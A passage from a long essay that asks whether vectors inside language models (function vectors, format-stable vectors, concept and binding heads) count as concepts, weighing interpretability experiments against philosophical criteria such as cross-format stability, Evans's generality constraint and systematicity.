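In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar even when the relations differed, with an average similarity of 0.90. But function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain the difference. The format-stable vectors grouped mainly by relation, although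 format still had some influence. Their greater stability is expected, given how the heads were selected.

More surprisingly, the two methods selected mostly different heads. In all four models, no head was in the top five of both rankings, and the top twenty shared at most four. The rankings overlap more further down. In the smaller Llama model, the two lists of 100 heads have 28 in common, while random selection from its 1,024 heads would give about ten.

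### Steering towards "sweet"

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts that mixed pairs of antonyms with translations from English into French. When such a prompt ended with "salty", the larger Llama model's most probable next token was "sa", the beginning of the French translation "salé", at 49%. The antonym "sweet" had 2%. The researchers then added a vector for antonyms, taken from one of the three formats. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points.

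| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Format-stable vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards "su", the start of the French antonym "sucré". The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket, because the answers in those prompts had the form "(d)". This second vector had carried over how to begin an answer but not the antonym relation. The format-stable vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

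A further test shows that this antonym vector isn't limited to English. When the ambiguous prompts contained Spanish antonyms and translations from Spanish into English, format-stable vectors from English prompts pushed the models towards the Spanish antonym. The models apparently took the relation from the vector and the language from the prompt.

"Salty" is a favourable example, though, because it shows one query at the layer where each vector worked best, and the researchers had tuned the vectors' strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across the other relations and models, the format-stable vectors were more consistent but had smaller effects. In earlier experiments by Opiełka and colleagues, neither kind of vector had much effect when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

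### Is either vector the concept?

These results suggest a sceptical argument:

1. A vector is a model's concept of an antonym only if it stays the same across formats and the model uses it to find antonyms.
2. The function vector doesn't stay the same across formats.
3. The model doesn't use the format-stable vector to find antonyms.
4. Therefore, neither vector is the model's concept of an antonym.

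The support for the third premise comes from patching. Opiełka and colleagues also patched heads from one format into another, in case the original method had favoured heads tied to a format. This test again picked out heads that contribute to function vectors, and none of the heads that were most stable across formats.

But the format-stable vector does steer the model, so later layers can probably respond to it. It seems to need a relation that is already in the prompt. In the 2025 experiments, when the prompt had no examples, function vectors for antonyms got the larger Llama model to give the right answer 58% of the time, compared with only 2% for format-stable vectors. Patching could also miss heads that strengthen a relation once the model has found it, because it starts from a prompt whose examples no longer share one. And because it restores one head at a time, it could miss heads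 that only have an effect together.

However, the steering experiments multiplied the vector by ten in that model. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this shows what the model can respond to, but not what it responds to in ordinary processing. Still, the effects were orderly, and interference with neighbouring directions would not explain why an English vector produces Spanish antonyms in a Spanish prompt. A better test of the third premise would be to switch off the format-stable heads at their normal strength and see whether the model gets worse at finding antonyms in every format.

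The first premise assumes that one vector has to do both jobs. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the format-stable heads may detect the relation and the function-vector heads carry it out. They cite two features in another model that fit this division. One is active whenever a text mentions capitals, and the other is active just before the model names one. If so, the format-stable vector could be the concept, and the function vectors could be different ways of acting on it. Similarly, a person who knows what an antonym is does different things to tick a box and to write a word.

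Their second hypothesis is that the format-stable heads are a backup that plays no part in normal processing. The model would then have separate skills for French antonyms and multiple-choice antonyms, and the vector that unites them would normally be unused. Both sets of heads are in similar layers, so it isn't obvious that one passes its results to the other. The existing experiments don't show which hypothesis is right, so the third premise is still unproven.

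The second premise is well supported, but it matters less than it seems to. In a multiple-choice prompt, the correct next token is a bracket or a letter, so a vector that drives the answer has to change with the format. This makes the function vector look more like a plan for answering than a concept. Even if the argument succeeds against both vectors, it doesn't show that the model has no concept of an antonym, because the similarity method was designed to find heads that encode all seven relations at once and may have missed a head that responds only to antonyms.

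### No stable vector for "next"

In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for the relations "previous" and "next". They tested both with familiar lists, such as the days of the week and the alphabet, and with rows of symbols in which the model had to find the letter or word just before or after an asterisk. No attention head had a similarity score above 0.16 for these relations, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for antonym, category and translation. The vectors for "next" in a list and "next" in a row of letters formed separate groups.

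Even so, the larger Llama model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the others correctly. It could have learned separately that Tuesday follows Monday and that $b$ follows $a$. To test this, the researchers used puzzles like "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", first with the ordinary alphabet and then with a rearranged one printed in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to 10% when two letters had moved, and to zero when ten had. A model with one reusable concept of "next" should have done better, since the prompt gave the new order. But the Llama model failed most of the puzzles even with the ordinary alphabet, so they may have been too hard for other reasons.

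The method also detects only similarities between directions. Models arrange the days of the week around a circle, so they could find the next day by rotating one step around it. That rotation moves Monday and Friday in different directions, so there might be no single "next" direction to find. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such a representation.

### Words that keep their meaning in another language

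There is evidence that some components representing word meanings are both stable across languages and causally active. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found them by studying how models copy text (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). Suppose a model splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Attention heads called token induction heads copy one token at a time. After a "w", they find an earlier "w" in the text and raise the probability of the token that followed it, here "ax".

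Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word, which they call concept induction heads. They patched each head's output at the position just before the word began, and measured whether this made the word's second token more probable later on. A head that promotes the second token, "ax", before the model has produced the first, "w", probably carries more than one token. To check that such heads weren't simply copying several tokens in a row, they repeated the test with random tokens, and the largest effects were at most a third as big. The heads also tended to take their information from the last token of a word, where the model has had the chance to combine the word's tokens.

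They then switched off each kind of head while models completed lists of words. Without its concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without its token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. When asked to copy a sentence in that state, it often paraphrased it instead. Another model with its token heads off rewrote a loop in a computer program as a shorter expression with the same result. Feucht and colleagues compare this paraphrasing to the errors of a patient with a brain injury who read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The pattern was similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

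To test whether the concept heads carry meaning independently of language, the experimenters took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the word in the German–Russian prompt, but into English instead of Russian. The experimenters could therefore change the word's meaning and the output language separately, although they caution that the representations may still be biased towards English.

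This result limits how far we can extend the sceptical argument. The researchers chose the concept heads for their causal effect, and the heads' outputs also worked in a new pair of languages. For "child", then, the vectors that affect the model's output also seem to be the stable ones, which is not the case for "antonym". The evidence is narrower than the format tests, because every prompt asked the model to translate a single word. The two kinds of head also overlap somewhat, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the strongest function-vector head.

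### Stable vectors and stable relations

In a weaker kind of stability, the vectors change but the relations between them stay the same. Suppose that in one context the vector for France is (1, 0), the one for Belgium is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for China is (0, 1). In another context, all three are rotated by 90 degrees, so France is (0, 1), Belgium is (−0.6, 0.8) and China is (−1, 0). France is still close to Belgium and perpendicular to China. But France now has the vector that China had before, so weights that detect China in the first context would respond to France in the second.

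Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found this relational kind of stability. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. Many descriptions fit the moon, so the model has to get from different wordings to one concept. The prompts began with 1 to 120 examples of other descriptions and their words. The researchers computed the similarities between the model's vectors for all the concepts and compared them across prompts with different examples. The pattern of similarities after one example correlated at 0.800 with the pattern after 120. After 24 examples the correlation was 0.970, and accuracy had risen from about 80% to 89%.

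Models whose patterns resembled those of Llama 3 70B also did better on other tests of language and reasoning. Larger models tended both to resemble it more closely and to score higher, so this doesn't show that the pattern improves performance. The comparison is also between patterns of similarity, which would be the same whether the vectors stayed fixed or all rotated together. It is therefore good evidence that models organise concepts consistently, but not that later layers can use the same vector for the moon in every context.

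Opiełka and colleagues found that the format-stable vectors also depended on the number of examples in the prompt. The vectors grouped by surface format when there was one example and began to group by relation when there were two. One example rarely makes clear which relation the prompt is about, so a researcher who tested only one-example prompts might wrongly conclude that the model had no stable representation of the relation.

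### Vaughan's pigeons

Research on animals suggests another way to test whether different inputs share a concept, which is to change what one of them leads to and see whether the change spreads to the others. The best-known experiment is William Vaughan's, published in 1988. *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, by Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, describes how he divided 40 slides of trees into two arbitrary sets and rewarded pigeons for responding to one set but not the other. Once they had learned this, he reversed the rewards many times. At first the birds did badly after each reversal, but their accuracy early in a reversal session gradually rose, according to Goodman (2011) in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*. Eventually they needed to see only a few slides with the new rewards before changing their response to the rest of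 the set.

All the slides showed trees, so the birds couldn't have done this by grouping similar pictures. The experiment therefore meets the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's condition for true concepts: what an animal learns about some members of a class should spread to the others by more than their appearance would explain. Vaughan's test is also less likely than a similarity score to pick up a representation that doesn't affect behaviour, because a response can spread from one picture to another only if something that links them does affect behaviour.

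A shared concept doesn't require identical representations, either. Urcuioli points out in *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* that pigeons can treat two pictures as equivalent and still tell them apart, much as we treat shoes and ties alike as clothing but wear them on different parts of the body. How similar two vectors need to be depends on what the rest of the system does with them. In the 2025 experiments, format-stable vectors for English and French antonyms had an average similarity of 0.8 and steered the model about equally well. The similarity between English open-ended and multiple-choice vectors was only slightly lower, at 0.7, but the multiple-choice vectors had almost no effect.

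The pigeons' behaviour may have a simple explanation. Urcuioli describes the psychologist Clark Hull's idea that stimuli with a shared history come to produce the same anticipation, so a new response attached to that anticipation extends to all of them. The birds would then still be using one internal state for all the stimuli. But the slides in each of Vaughan's sets had only their history of rewards in common, so it is hard to say what that state would represent beyond "the slides that go together". The ability also has limits. Jitsumori and colleagues taught four pigeons several overlapping pairings of patterns and tested whether they would link patterns they had never learned to pair. Two of the birds did, each for only one of the two untrained pairings.

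A comparable test for a language model would be to train it further on English texts in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, then ask about the capital in Chinese. If the Chinese answer changed too, while answers about other countries stayed the same, the model would be using something shared between the two languages. Meng and colleagues' edit of the Eiffel Tower's location was a weaker version of this test, because the other wordings of the fact it spread to were all in English.

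## Combining freely with other concepts

Many philosophers require a concept to combine with a thinker's other concepts, including in combinations the thinker has never encountered. They require this because a model that could represent that France is large and that Belgium is poor, but not that France is poor, would seem to lack a full grasp of France or of poverty. A vector could represent France in every language and question format and still fail this requirement if the model could use it in only a few thoughts.

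### Evans's constraint

Gareth Evans gave this requirement its best-known form in 1982 and called it the generality constraint. If someone can think that a is F, they must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", whatever other property G they have a conception of. As Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out, he meant the subject of the thought to be replaceable too. He placed the thought that a is F where two series cross:

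- a is F, a is G, a is H, and so on
- a is F, b is F, c is F, and so on

A person with concepts of France, Belgium and China, and of being large, poor and cold, should therefore be able to entertain nine thoughts, one for each pairing of a country with a property. On Evans's view, they only have to know what it would be for each thought to be true, not believe it.

His reason for the constraint starts from that knowledge, as Lievers explains in *The Structure of Thoughts*. To know what it would be for France to be poor, a person needs an idea of France, which distinguishes it from every other object, and a concept of being poor. They can use either one without the other. Someone who thinks that France is large and that Belgium is poor has both, so they have everything they need to think that France is poor.

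Evans also assumed that each object differs from all others in one fundamental way, and that our thoughts about objects depend on grasping that difference. Christopher Peacocke found this theory of identity questionable and derived the constraint from a weaker assumption, that having a concept is knowing what it is for something to be what the concept refers to. A person who thinks that France is large knows this for "France" and "large", and also understands what it means to combine a subject with a predicate. If they also have the concept of being poor, they have everything they need to think that France is poor.

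Both derivations assume that thoughts have parts. Lievers observes that this assumption needs defending, because a structured sentence might express an unstructured thought. This could happen in a language model, since the model might store a common sentence as a single item.

### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the assumption in 1988, in an attack on the neural networks of the time. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

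1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts in a structure, the explanation is easy, because a mind that can build one of these thoughts has all it needs to build the other.
4. A neural network can represent the first sentence without representing Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing as parts of it, so nothing guarantees that it can represent the second.
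5. Therefore, a neural network can explain this feature of the mind only by implementing a system with such parts.

This feature is called systematicity. To show that it involves more than behaviour, Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker could memorise them as a list and use all four perfectly. But a list with one sentence missing would work just as well for the other three, so memorising a list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four. A speaker who has *a*, *b*, *R* and a rule for combining them can form all four.

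A system with parts would also have gaps if one added a rule that only *a* may come first, which weakens the contrast between steps 3 and 4. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but say that systems with parts are systematic by default, since a gap takes extra work to produce. Step 4 also doesn't rule out that training might give a network reusable parts. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, agreed that networks aren't automatically systematic and set out to build the parts from vectors.

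Swapping the France and China vectors is a small test of this kind, covering two countries and three questions. Unfamiliar combinations would be a harder test, since all six of these must be common in training data and the model could have learned each one separately.

### Caesar, timelines and honeybees

Taken literally, the constraint implies that anyone who can think that Julius Caesar was a general and that seven is a prime number can also think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Evans avoided this by requiring the predicate to belong to a suitable category for the subject. Elisabeth Camp rejects that requirement, and Salje (2018), in *Talking our way to systematicity*, follows her. The sentence about Caesar is absurd, but we can still draw conclusions from it, such as that a prime number crossed the Rubicon. We also understand Macbeth when he calls life a walking shadow, which would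 be hard to explain if such combinations expressed no thought.

Philosophers disagree about why these sentences sound wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* lists syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations. If the explanation is pragmatic, and they sound wrong only because nobody would have a reason to say them, then we can still think the thoughts they express, and Evans didn't need the proviso.

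For testing a France vector, it seems better to avoid the dispute by using a sentence like "France is landlocked", which is false but makes sense. If a model couldn't represent "France is a prime number", defenders of the proviso would say there was nothing to represent, but they couldn't say that about "France is landlocked".

Some systems let their parts recombine freely, but only within limits set by their format. Salje's example is the timeline. We can put the French Revolution before or after the Battle of Waterloo, and move any event from one timeline to another, but we can't put the number seven on a timeline because it didn't happen at any time. In language, by contrast, the word "is" can connect almost any subject with almost any property. Following Camp, Salje thinks this lack of limits, rather than recombination itself, distinguishes language-like systems.

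Animals' representations, like timelines, may combine only in limited ways. A honeybee that has found food dances to show other bees the food's direction and distance. Direction and distance vary independently, so a bee that can signal "200 metres, towards the sun" and "900 metres, away from the sun" can also signal "900 metres, towards the sun". But as far as we know, she can't use a distance to represent another bee as 200 metres tall.

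Whether the bee meets the constraint depends on how many recombinations we require. Evans's official statement requires all the suitable ones, while Peter Carruthers, whom Clapp and Duhau discuss, requires only some. *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weaker version than Evans's. Clapp and Duhau warn that ordinary people may fail a very strong requirement, and that meeting a very weak one means little. So for the finding that a vector recombines to be useful, researchers also have to say what it recombines with and how many of the combinations they tried worked.

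### Thinking without a prompt

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp also requires stimulus independence. As Clapp and Duhau describe it, a creature can think a thought only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus. Imagine a toad that represents "fly, left" when there is a fly on its left and "fly, right" when there is one on its right, and never otherwise. Its representations recombine, but only because flies turn up in different places, and the toad couldn't use them to consider where a fly might be.

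This demand fits the idea that concepts are reused in thinking. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices*, complains that experiments on concepts mostly ask people to respond to a stimulus, although people also use concepts to work out what to do when no stimulus prompts them. But Quilty-Dunn argues that this independence from stimuli is not part of what makes something a concept. On this view, concepts are a certain kind of representation, and having them requires no particular mental ability. A young creature's perception may already represent objects with concepts, in a sentence-like structure, before the creature can use these representations in inference.

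A language model always responds to some text, but this doesn't make it fail Camp's test, which rules out only dependence on particular stimuli. If the France vector becomes active in response to "the country where Molière was born", it doesn't depend on the word "France". A model's output also becomes part of its input, so after a few paragraphs it may be responding mostly to text it wrote. The features for possible rhymes mentioned earlier are evidence of some independence, because they were active before any of those words appeared. A good test for the France vector would be to ask a model for an example of a republic and check whether the vector is active before the model names France.

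### Why adding vectors is not enough

To combine concepts, a model has to put their vectors together somehow. The simplest way is to add them, but this loses information. Suppose that the vector for Anji is (1, 0) and the one for Bryce is (0, 1). Then

$$\text{Anji} + \text{Bryce} = (1,1) = \text{Bryce} + \text{Anji}$$

so "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji" have the same sum. Including a vector for "loves" doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both. The sum records who is involved but not who loves whom. Similarly, adding the vectors for red, blue, circle and square doesn't tell us which shape is red. This is called the binding problem.

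Smolensky's solution was to give the roles vectors too. Let the lover be (1, 0) and the loved one (0, 1). As in the small memory for capitals, we multiply each person's vector by the transposed vector for their role (the outer product) and add the results. For "Anji loves Bryce" this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

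and for "Bryce loves Anji"

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices are different, and we can find the lover by multiplying each one by the lover vector. The first gives (1, 0), which is Anji, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Bryce. The memory for capitals kept its pairs in fixed weights, but a system has to build a new matrix of who loves whom for each sentence.

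The method also gives a kind of systematicity by default. If we can multiply a vector by the lover vector, we can also multiply it by the loved vector. A system that uses this method can therefore represent all four sentences about Anji and Bryce, including the two in which someone loves themselves.

Sums could also distinguish the two sentences if we gave Anji two unrelated vectors, one as lover and one as loved. But nothing would connect the two vectors, so the system might learn to handle Anji in one role and not the other, much as Wang and Sun suggest happens in the reversal curse. With outer products, the same Anji vector appears in both roles.

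The main drawback is size. If each person's vector has 5,000 numbers and each role vector has ten, the matrix has 50,000 numbers. Putting that thought into another role, as in "Chandra believes that Anji loves Bryce", takes 500,000 numbers. Multiplying position by position, as vector symbolic architectures do, keeps the size fixed but introduces noise.

### How transformers bind

Transformers keep a separate residual stream at each position in the text, so they can represent Anji and Bryce separately instead of squeezing the whole sentence into one vector. But a name's position doesn't determine its role. "Bryce is loved by Anji" mentions Bryce first, but Anji is the lover. To say who loves whom, the model also has to bring information about the right person to the position where it produces the answer.

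The most direct evidence on how models do this comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2024), who found what they call binding vectors. Sufficiently large language models use these vectors to bind entities, according to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025). You can think of a binding vector as a tag. Suppose a model reads "Anji lives in Lagos and Bryce lives in Lima". It could add the tag (1, 0) to its activations for Anji and Lagos, and (0, 1) to those for Bryce and Lima. An attention head would then find Anji's city by matching tags, since her tag's inner product is 1 with Lagos's tag and 0 with Lima's. If a researcher swapped the two cities' tags, the model should answer "Lima" when asked where Anji lives.

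Tags like these solve the binding problem using only addition, because the activations they mark stay at different positions. They would also allow free recombination, since the same tag could connect any person with any city. However, Vegner and colleagues point out that the experiments didn't test for systematicity, because they used verbs whose subject and object can't change places. In "Anji lives in Lagos", for example, a model could tell the subject from the object just by knowing that Anji is a person and Lagos is a city.

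Other evidence is mixed. In their translation experiments, Feucht and colleagues changed a word's meaning and the output language separately, which is a simple form of recombination. But Aljaafari and colleagues (2025), cited by Vegner and colleagues, found that models spread their representations of words and phrases across heads and layers instead of composing them systematically from tokens. Researchers have also long disagreed about the theory. Greff and colleagues (2020) argued that neural networks generalise less well than people because they can't solve the binding problem, while Ellie Pavlick (2023) argued that language models can already encode and process symbols.

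To test whether a France vector combines freely with other concepts, researchers could use a verb whose subject and object can be swapped, such as "invaded". They would give the model "France invaded Belgium" or "Belgium invaded France" and replace the France vector with the China vector in each. When asked who invaded and who was invaded, the model should answer China in France's role and keep Belgium in its original role.

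### The pet fish problem

Even without roles, combining can go wrong if the vectors represent what is typical. When people think of a typical pet, they think of something like a dog or a cat. Shea gives a salmon or a trout as the typical fish, but the typical pet fish is more like a goldfish. We can describe each with five numbers, which record whether it is furry, lives indoors, lives in water, ends up on a plate and swims in a bowl:

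| | Furry | Indoors | In water | On a plate | In a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Pet fish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is half furry and half edible, and it has no bowl. No single formula applied to one column at a time would fix this, because pets have a 1 and fish have a 0 in both of the first two columns, but pet fish have a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. The bowl isn't typical of either pets or fish, so it has to come from somewhere else, presumably what we know about pet fish.

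Fodor used cases like "pet fish" to argue that concepts are not prototypes, because concepts combine predictably and prototypes don't. Shea's distinction between concepts and conceptions allows a similar answer. "Pet fish" plausibly refers to whatever is both a pet and a fish, which follows from what "pet" and "fish" refer to. The idea that a typical pet fish is a goldfish belongs to the conception of pet fish, which may draw on knowledge stored with one or both concepts.

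This should make us careful with mean-difference vectors. A vector for pets may already contain dogs and cats. Adding it to the vector for fish might steer the model towards a furry salmon, but that wouldn't prove the model can't combine the concepts. In ordinary processing, attention could bring "pet" to the position of "fish", and an MLP layer could then retrieve goldfish in response to the combination, just as it retrieves facts when given a name.

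We could test whether the model has combined the concepts or only retrieved the prototype by asking about an unusual case. If someone keeps a pike in a tank and is fond of it, the pike is a pet fish, although it is very different from a goldfish. If the pike doesn't activate the vector for pet fish, the vector probably stands for the prototype.

### Four unit tests

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned some of Fodor's conditions on concepts into tests. The tests used five vision models, all much older than current systems, and simple pictures of shapes. The pictures fell into 18 classes with invented names, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

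Lovering and Pavlick first tested whether a model's labels depended on the right features of a picture. They changed one feature at a time, and the models gave the right label about 98% of the time. When they trained the models on pictures in which 99% of each class had the same colour, pretrained models still got about 75% right on pictures without this pattern, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

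Next, they tested whether "horizontal" had the same representation in different combinations. They trained a probe to detect the layout of ovals with clean edges, then tested it on other shapes and edges. Accuracy was around 75% even when the probe was trained on only one class for each layout. In the third test, they removed the information about layout from the activations, after which probes could no longer detect the layout but could usually still detect the shape and the edge.

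All five models failed the fourth test, which checked whether a model uses its representations of the parts to name the whole. After losing the information about layout, a model should have confused classes that differed only in layout, but the models still told them apart far more often than chance. They seem to have had reusable representations of the parts without relying on them for this. One explanation is that a model represents "horizontal" and "oval" but also has a separate representation of the combination, and uses only that one to produce the label. Another is that removing only the most prominent direction left some layout information behind. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more directions, the models got worse at everything.

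The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the parts had any effect. It also can't show whether a model solves the binding problem. Being horizontal and oval is the same as being oval and horizontal, so adding the parts would be enough.

### A network trained to recombine

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) claimed in *Nature* to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a transformer to recombine words. They gave it many small artificial languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Each input contained examples from one language and a new phrase to interpret. At test, the model had to interpret phrases in a new language from the examples in the input, with its weights fixed.

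The main test languages had three operations. "Thrice" repeats a disc three times, "surround" puts one disc on both sides of another, and "after" reverses the order of the phrases on either side of it. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, so the model had to combine it with the operations for the first time. If that colour is yellow, "red surround yellow after yellow thrice" should produce three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red.

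Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni described as perfectly systematic. It could interpret "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", but it often failed when the first word was "red" instead. They tried 100 random phrases, each with every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

Details that shouldn't matter also affected the results. For the phrase starting with "red", the model was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green but only 16% when it was yellow. Changing the order of the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

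The model was worst with new operations. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The model couldn't learn "nine times" when Goodale and Mascarenhas substituted it for "thrice", and it couldn't learn "once" either. It even failed to copy answers of these lengths from its input. They also trained new models without any operations of length four, and these models couldn't reliably learn "four times", although their training included both shorter and longer operations.

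These failures tell against Lake and Baroni's claim, and not only on Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that good behaviour wouldn't have explained why systematic minds have no gaps, but the model's behaviour had gaps too. The results concern one small network, though. A model trained on ordinary text has seen far more varied combinations. (GPT-4 got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but it is an old model by now.)

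Variety in training does seem to matter. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, trained networks on commands like "run twice and jump", which join two clauses. They kept one verb out of one of the clauses throughout training, then always put it there in the test. What they varied was the mix of verbs in the other clause, measured by its entropy:

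$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

With eight verbs, the entropy is 0 bits if the clause always contains the same verb and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. The networks did better as entropy rose, even without any special design for recombining. Presumably a network trained on a verb in only one setting gains little from representing the verb and the setting separately. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks aren't systematic by default, but also suggests the right training data can make them more systematic.

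### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Vegner and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse systematic behaviour with systematic representation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representation, but most tests measure behaviour. Vegner and colleagues describe how demanding a test is using distinctions that Robert Hadley drew in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations in which each word is in a position where it has occurred before. For example, it might learn "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and then understand "Mary loves John". It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in new positions, such as "Mary" as the subject when it has only seen "Mary" as the object. Hadley's intermediate level extends weak systematicity to clauses inside other clauses.

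Many popular tests require only weak systematicity, and even a harder test may have an easier solution. Lake and Baroni introduced a test called SCAN in 2018, with commands like those in the entropy experiment. Bastings and colleagues argued the same year that simple tricks were enough to do well on it.

A model's failure to recombine concepts can also be misleading. On a test that asks models to translate sentences into logical formulas, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that didn't affect their meaning. The same models then did much better on some of the new structures. In another experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) could read off from a transformer's activations the variables it needed to recombine, but the transformer still failed on new combinations. It had something like systematic representations but didn't use them,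 and it succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received these variables as input.

Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers need to look inside a model as well as test its behaviour. They add that strong systematicity may be impossible to establish in large pretrained models, because we don't know what was in their training data. This is a serious problem for a France vector, since almost any sensible sentence about France may have appeared in that data. Researchers could avoid the problem by inventing a country, describing it in the prompt and testing whether the model can use it in every role. They could also intervene on the France vector in sentences that are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. If the same vector makes the right contribution each time, it is hard to see how the model could be relying on stored sentences.

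### Are people fully systematic?

It may be unfair to demand so much from a model if people don't meet the standard either. Evans himself conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that our thinking "only approximately conforms" to. Salje quotes a doubt from Zoltán Szabó, who asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch" and "without an hour". The objection can be put like this:

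1. People have concepts.
2. People can't entertain every grammatical combination of their concepts.
3. Therefore, having concepts doesn't require being able to entertain every combination.

Salje distinguishes knowing what would make a phrase true from knowing only what its words mean and how they fit together. We do understand "within a watch" in the weaker sense, so one could resist the second step by accepting that lower standard for understanding. But the lower standard is of little use for testing vectors, because a model could meet it without representing the situation the phrase would describe.

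A better reply is that not every failure counts against a person's concepts. A brain injury may stop someone from thinking a particular thought, or they may lose consciousness each time they try. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may respond oddly to sentences about him. These failures have causes outside the representations, and failures of this kind shouldn't count against a model's concepts either. A model that loses track of a sentence with twelve nested clauses may still have systematic representations, just as a person may.

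A shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain all the failures of Lake and Baroni's network. It could explain why the network failed to repeat a disc nine times, but not why it failed to repeat one once. The network's difficulty with yellow is also hard to attribute to anything except the way it learned to represent particular words and colours.

So the objection shows that a vector can count as a concept without combining with every other concept, but some failures to combine still count against it. Suppose a model can represent "France is large" and "Belgium is poor" but not "France is poor". Its France vector may still be a concept if the failure is due to a long or confusing prompt. But if the model fails because it never met that sentence in training, the vector is probably only part of some stored combinations.

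Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no trouble with their versions of the task, such as "four times" after examples of three and five. But Lake and Baroni gave their human participants only a handful of complex phrases, so we don't yet know how people would do on the ones the network got wrong.

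## Supporting inferences

A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever someone shows it something red. The philosopher Robert Brandom uses such a parrot to separate having a concept from merely responding reliably. The parrot may pick out red things as accurately as we do, but it draws no conclusions from what it says. It doesn't infer that the thing has a colour or that it isn't green, and hearing that something is scarlet gives it no reason to say "red". The argument runs roughly as follows:

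1. The parrot distinguishes red things from others as reliably as a person does.
2. The parrot doesn't have the concept of red.
3. What it lacks is mastery of the inferences that lead to and from "this is red".
4. Therefore, having the concept of red requires mastering some of these inferences.

Without inference, the parrot would gain little from the other abilities it lacks, such as combining "red" with its other words or thinking about red things when there are none around. A creature that could think "France is poor" but conclude nothing from it would gain nothing by having the thought. A vector that is active whenever a text mentions France might likewise support no inferences, so we also need to know what the model can conclude using it.

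### Which inferences?

Christopher Peacocke made the requirement more exact in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He holds that each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be disposed to do in order to have it. To have the concept of "and", for example, a thinker must find these steps compelling, without having derived them from anything else:

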